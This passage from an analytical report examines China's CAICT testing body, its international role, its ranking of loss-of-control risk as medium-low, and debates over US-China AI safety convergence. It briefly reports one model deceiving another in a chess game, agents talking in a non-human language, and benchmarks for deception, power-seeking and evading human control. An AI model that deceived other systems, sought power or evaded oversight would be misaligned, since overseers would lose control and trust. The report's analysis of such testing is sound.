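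The association grew out of China's wish to join an international network of AI safety institutes. In late 2024 the United States was preparing to host the network's first meeting. Sheehan reports that foreign contacts told China it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Parts of the Chinese bureaucracy competed to run the new institute, and the government settled on an association of existing bodies.

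This history helps explain why CnAISDA does so little testing. Singer and colleagues concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, which suggests that Chinese developers were not its main audience. Members such as CAICT ran evaluations, but Singer and colleagues found the quality and nature of those evaluations "sometimes unclear".

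*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by the same three authors in AI Frontiers that October, lists CAICT's Wei Kai among CnAISDA's leaders. It also reports that CnAISDA had reissued a set of company safety commitments first published by CAICT's alliance, but that DeepSeek, which had signed the original, was missing from the new version. It concludes that CnAISDA had so far taken "little substantive action" on risks of global scale.

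Membership in CnAISDA gives CAICT an international platform but no new powers. A foreign institute that asked CnAISDA about testing would probably end up talking to CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab anyway.

Wei Kai's next appointment may matter more, because it gives him a say in rules that CAICT could not impose by itself. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety and made him one of its four vice-chairs, as Concordia AI reported. The chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, and the other vice-chairs come from bodies that include the national cybersecurity emergency team and a police research institute. The group's priorities for 2026 include standards for AI agents and safety guardrails. TC260's standards have shaped what companies must test before the CAC lets them launch. Wei shares his influence with the security agencies, though, and the CAC still decides how to enforce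 the rules.

### Proposals for contact between testers

In November 2023, before any of these bodies existed in China, CAICT recommended in a paper on governing large models that experts from different countries explore evaluation methods together, while respecting each side's "political security". At the TC260 group's first meeting, Zhou went further and suggested that countries might recognise each other's evaluation results. Mutual recognition would be hard while most of CAICT's results stay anonymous.

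That July, Sheehan (2026) made a more modest proposal, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI out of self-interest, without waiting for a binding agreement. Officials and experts would share warnings about new threats and some of their methods for finding dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design new pathogens or evade human control.

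The main danger in sharing test methods is that someone who learns how to check whether a model can design a pathogen may also learn something about how to build a model that can. Sheehan accepts this and would share only methods that add far more to safety than to capability, such as, in his example, a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would have to rely on judgement, and they might disagree most about the most important methods. His fallback is to discuss general approaches to testing, which is safer, but each side would learn less.

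Another objection is that China could describe tests it does not run. Sheehan replies that the talks need not depend on trust, because a detailed conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. This seems right in CAICT's case. Outsiders do not know whether it has working tests for deception and loss of control, and experienced evaluators could learn a good deal by meeting the people who write its tests. Sheehan also admits that such a meeting would not show that anyone acts on the results. He would end the talks if China treated safety as something to trade for access to American chips.

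American law and politics add practical obstacles. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another CnAISDA member, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names. The AI Frontiers essay notes that the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but that its limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI, which is likely to discourage such contact.

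Some methods have spread without official talks. Shanghai AI Lab used Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, in its evaluations of frontier risks, and CAISI used it for part of its work on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Using the same software removes one technical barrier to repeating another country's tests, though it does not guarantee comparable results.

The American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. The first round took place that September within the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks. Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing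 advanced models before their release", as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

That is close to CAICT's field, but the public announcements do not appear to give CAICT a role in the talks, though it could have contributed through MIIT without public mention. At the two governments' earlier AI dialogue in 2024, the Chinese delegation included MIIT and the American one included the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent. Sheehan has suggested that the CAC could lead a working group on testing if the new dialogue takes up the subject seriously. CAICT's evaluators would be more likely to take part in that group than in a meeting of trade officials.

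## What does CAICT's work show about Chinese thinking on frontier risk?

CAICT has mentioned extreme AI risks in its papers since 2021, and its researchers clearly know the arguments. It is harder to tell how much weight they give those arguments. In November 2025 CAICT ranked AI risks by how urgently they need governing and put loss of human control below data leaks from chatbots. Foreign analysts disagree about whether China shares Western worries about frontier AI, partly because they rely on different documents, few of which CAICT wrote.

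### What CAICT has written since 2021

In their 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI, CAICT and JD advised caution about research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The paper came out more than a year before ChatGPT.

CAICT was more explicit in its November 2023 report on governing large models. It wrote that many AI researchers had warned that powerful models, if not properly controlled, "could surpass human intelligence and become the dominant force on Earth", with catastrophic consequences. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* points out that "controlled" here clearly refers, at least partly, to human control of the machines. CAICT linked the danger to the fact that developers often cannot predict a model's abilities until they have trained it. Still, it attributed the warning to others, and the same list of risks included sexist stereotypes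 and students using ChatGPT to write their essays. A CAICT white paper the following month mentioned "extinction risk" without discussing what might cause it.

In a mid-2024 report on its Fangsheng platform, CAICT called AI's hidden safety risks a "sword of Damocles" and cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on the danger of AI "taking over" humanity. It cited him when explaining one of the platform's four purposes, supporting regulators. None of the twelve categories in the first published round of tests covered this danger directly, and the closest was "anti-human tendencies". Citing a famous scientist is an easy way to justify a testing programme, so the citation is weaker evidence of CAICT's priorities than its choice of tests.

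CAICT's attitude to AGI was not purely cautious either. In February 2024 its laboratory was developing a system for testing AGI, which it defined by six capabilities, including autonomy and creativity. The announcement named two obstacles to progress, neither of them a safety concern: experts did not agree on a technical framework, and the commercial uses were unclear.

Some of CAICT's later examples are weak. Its 2025 governance slides, which Ding discussed in ChinAI, list "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of more capable models. They also describe a chess game in which DeepSeek convinced ChatGPT that the rules had changed and won after several illegal moves. In its November 2025 safety report, CAICT illustrated the risk of self-awareness with AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language. Agents might do this because it is faster or because a developer told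 them to, so the case is weak evidence of self-awareness.

### Why loss of control ranks "medium-low"

The 58-page November 2025 report contains CAICT's clearest statement of priorities. It ranks risks by severity, likelihood, and the maturity of the technology involved. The table is based on Concordia AI's summary.

| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Present in current systems | None given |
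| Medium | Relatively low | High | High | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
| Medium-low | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Self-awareness and loss of control linked to AGI |
| Low | Varies | Varies | Varies | Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage |

CAICT gives loss of control the highest severity rating, but low scores for likelihood and technological maturity reduce its overall rating. CAICT considers loss of control unlikely in the near term largely because the technology is immature, so immaturity lowers the rating twice.

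An analyst who multiplied severity by likelihood could easily rank the risks differently. Suppose a data leak is certain this year and does 1 unit of harm, while loss of control has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would do a million units. The expected harm is 1 unit for the leak and 100 for loss of control. These numbers are invented, and CAICT could fairly reply that nobody knows the real ones. It could also say that the ranking is about what to govern first, and regulators can do more today about leaks than about AGI. CAICT did add that loss of control deserves long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

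Under this method, a risk should move up the list as the technology matures. Three months after the report, CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that, in its own monitoring of frontier models, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. CAICT therefore has reason to revisit the ranking.

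The ranking does match where CAICT has put its effort. CAICT warned in the same report that coding models could make large-scale, autonomous cyberattacks possible, and it published detailed results on that danger. So far it has studied this risk, which current models already pose, more closely than any other frontier risk.

### The missing weapons

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) on the conference, China's largest AI event, called his remarks significant because of CAICT's role in testing and standards. Concordia AI found it "surprising" that CAICT's safety report four months later did not discuss CBRN risks.

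The audience may explain part of the difference. Yu spoke at a session organised by CnAISDA, and the other speakers included Hinton and the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. The safety report was mainly for Chinese readers. If CAICT raises CBRN risks mostly with foreign audiences, Yu's speech is a poor guide to what CAICT will test.

But official documents could discuss the subject. Three days after CAICT's report, a Chinese government white paper on arms control described the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals (those with both civilian and military uses) as "increasingly prominent". CAICT had included dangerous chemicals in its first round of tests, and the new version of its benchmark covers "misuse in dangerous domains", which could include CBRN. One speech and one omission are too little evidence to judge how seriously CAICT takes these weapons.

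### Rights or power?

Foreign readers can also see more concern about frontier risk in CAICT's work than is there. The 2024 benchmark included an item called *quanli suqiu* under the heading "AI consciousness". Ding translated this in ChinAI as "Appeal for power", while Elmgren and Guest chose "appeals for rights". A reader who sees "power" may think of power-seeking, the worry that an AI system will try to gain resources and influence because they help with almost any goal. A CAICT test for that in 2024 would be notable.

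The Chinese words for "rights" (权利) and "power" (权力) are both pronounced *quánlì*, and only the second character differs. CAICT's infographic prints the word for "rights". But it also contains two obvious typing errors, as *Chinese AISI Counterparts* explains:

- "Input security" (输入安全) appears twice, and one of the two should presumably be "output security" (输出安全).
- "Relating to explosives" (涉爆) stands next to an item on sexual content, where "relating to violence" (涉暴) would make more sense. Both are pronounced *shèbào*.

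The second error is the kind that would turn "power" into "rights", since many people type Chinese by entering the sound and picking the characters from a list. So Elmgren and Guest took the possibility seriously, but they still thought "rights" more likely because they found at least two Chinese legal texts that use the same phrase for AI systems asking humans to grant them rights. Their reading seems better, and it also fits the heading "AI consciousness".

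Even if CAICT had meant "power", the item would not show that CAICT tests for power-seeking, because the item concerns only what a model writes. A model might write that it wants power because it was trained on novels about robots, and a model that did seek power might not say so. A proper test would give the model a task, tools and a chance to acquire access it did not need, then record what it did.

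Elmgren and Guest thought CAICT might only have wanted to stop models from giving users the impression that they have desires, rather than to examine the models' aims. Flames, the Shanghai AI Lab benchmark, similarly treats "self-awareness" as one of several human-like traits that a safe model should not display. The item was not among the twelve categories in CAICT's first published round, so it received no separate score.

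Other Chinese researchers have been more direct. *CRiskEval*, a Chinese-language benchmark, explicitly lists power-seeking among the dangerous goals it covers, so readers don't have to infer its purpose from a single noun. It has 14,888 multiple-choice questions on seven types of frontier risk, with every answer assigned a risk level by people. Most of the Chinese models tested showed risky tendencies of more than 40 percent. This benchmark also measures only models' answers about what they would do.

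### The companies' promises

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, signed the AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and support research on frontier safety. The tests were to include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

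Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared this text with the commitments made by a mostly Western group of companies at the Seoul AI summit that May. Some of the wording was identical, and he thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. He also considered MIIT's backing significant because earlier AIIA recommendations had foreshadowed Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

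The main thing the Chinese commitments lacked was red lines. The Seoul signatories promised to define which risks they would not accept and what they would do if a model crossed those limits. Singer suggested that such limits might have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. The omission weakens the Chinese commitments considerably, because a company could test a model, find that it was dangerous, and release it without clearly breaking its promise.

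Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) called the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken, but noted that they were not binding. Concordia AI was encouraged that CAICT had asked the signatories to report on their safety teams and test data by mid-March 2025 and pointed them to the risk policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as references.

Outsiders have learned little from the follow-up so far. When CnAISDA reissued the commitments in July 2025, CAICT and the AIIA launched a website summarising 43 practices that companies used to carry them out. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic. The reissued text added a promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields" without defining the term, and it dropped the original's references to agents and embodied AI (AI in robots and other physical machines).

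It is unclear which companies are still committed. Concordia AI counted five new signatories "joining the original group of 17 companies", whereas AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. The website may list everyone who signed either version. AI Frontiers argued that compliance would be the real test. The record gives little reason for confidence, since by October 2025 none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was patchy.

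In February 2026, 13 companies signed separate AIIA commitments on agent safety. Concordia AI cites these as evidence that the alliance was working on the subject before OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread rapidly in China and prompted a series of official warnings. The alliance then began testing the cloud platforms that host the agent, and researchers from CAICT and two universities disclosed a flaw in OpenClaw and published a patch. Outsiders can check whether the patch works, although it is a smaller step than the 13 companies' commitments.

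### The dispute over convergence

The commitments are the main part of CAICT's work that features in the debate over whether Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, saw "mounting evidence" that China shares concerns about catastrophic risks. He relied mostly on statements by leading scientists, such as the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, and on a Communist Party decision of July 2024 that called for oversight of AI safety. The party placed this call near food safety and biosecurity and covered AI-generated content in a different section, so Sheehan inferred that it had large-scale threats to the public in mind.

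Sheehan cautioned that an official explainer of the decision discussed jobs and privacy instead of frontier risks, and that Chinese leaders worried at least as much about falling behind the United States. He did not use CAICT's work as evidence. The part that best supports his view is its testing of whether coding models help with cyberattacks, a danger that Western institutes also study. CAICT's statements on loss of control are weaker evidence because no published test results back them.

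Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further in *Import AI 422* (Clark, 2025), with the headline "China cares about the same safety risks as us". The study behind the headline came from Shanghai AI Lab, so it is evidence of what one state-backed laboratory can do, but it is not evidence about CAICT.

That same month Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, criticised Sheehan, Clark and Singer by name. He argued that the companies' promises to make AI "safe" must be read alongside the standards for the internet regulator's review. The standards require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and cover 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to them. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two recommended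 none and praised the government's record instead.

In its November 2025 report, CAICT admitted that Chinese tests focus more on domestic law and values than on frontier risks. That admission is better evidence for Colville's case than the commitments are. Others have read the Chinese standards as Colville does. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from December 2025, found that the standards reflect the leadership's fear of content the party objects to. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* cites research showing that political requirements have become more deeply embedded in the standards.

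A company can censor its chatbot and also worry about cyberattacks. Ten companies' work on the standards shows that they knew the censorship rules, but not that their red-teaming covers nothing else. CAICT's coding tests had nothing to do with socialist values. But a list of shared dangers does not answer Colville's further point. Some people who study catastrophic risk count among the dangers AI that helps authoritarian governments manipulate public opinion. On that view, the political part of CAICT's benchmark rewards models for becoming more dangerous.

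For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* (March 2026), Nick Corvino posed as a student start-up and asked online vendors to help him through the regulator's review. They quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). He concluded that much of what counts as safety work in China is closer to ideological compliance, and that regulators had shown little interest in CBRN misuse or in models that pursue the wrong goals.

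Corvino does not discuss CAICT, but his argument gives another reason to doubt that many companies will volunteer for its tests of deception or loss of control. That may change, since Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks. The report weakens Corvino's description of the regulator's interests. If the regulator makes companies test for these risks, CAICT will have a reason to develop the tests.

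### Concordia AI's current view

Concordia AI has followed the subject for longer, through reports that include 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety. By mid-2026, Concordia AI's database showed 50 to 60 safety papers a month, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of a visit from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. These counts support Sheehan's view that Chinese scientists are taking the subject more seriously, but they don't show what CAICT tests.

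Concordia AI has become more positive about CAICT in its newsletter. In late 2025 it noted that CAICT gave loss of control low priority and did not mention CBRN risks. In spring 2026 it described CAICT as one of China's most prominent government-backed testers and welcomed the formal inclusion of frontier risks in CAICT's benchmark, though it could not tell when CAICT would test for all of them.
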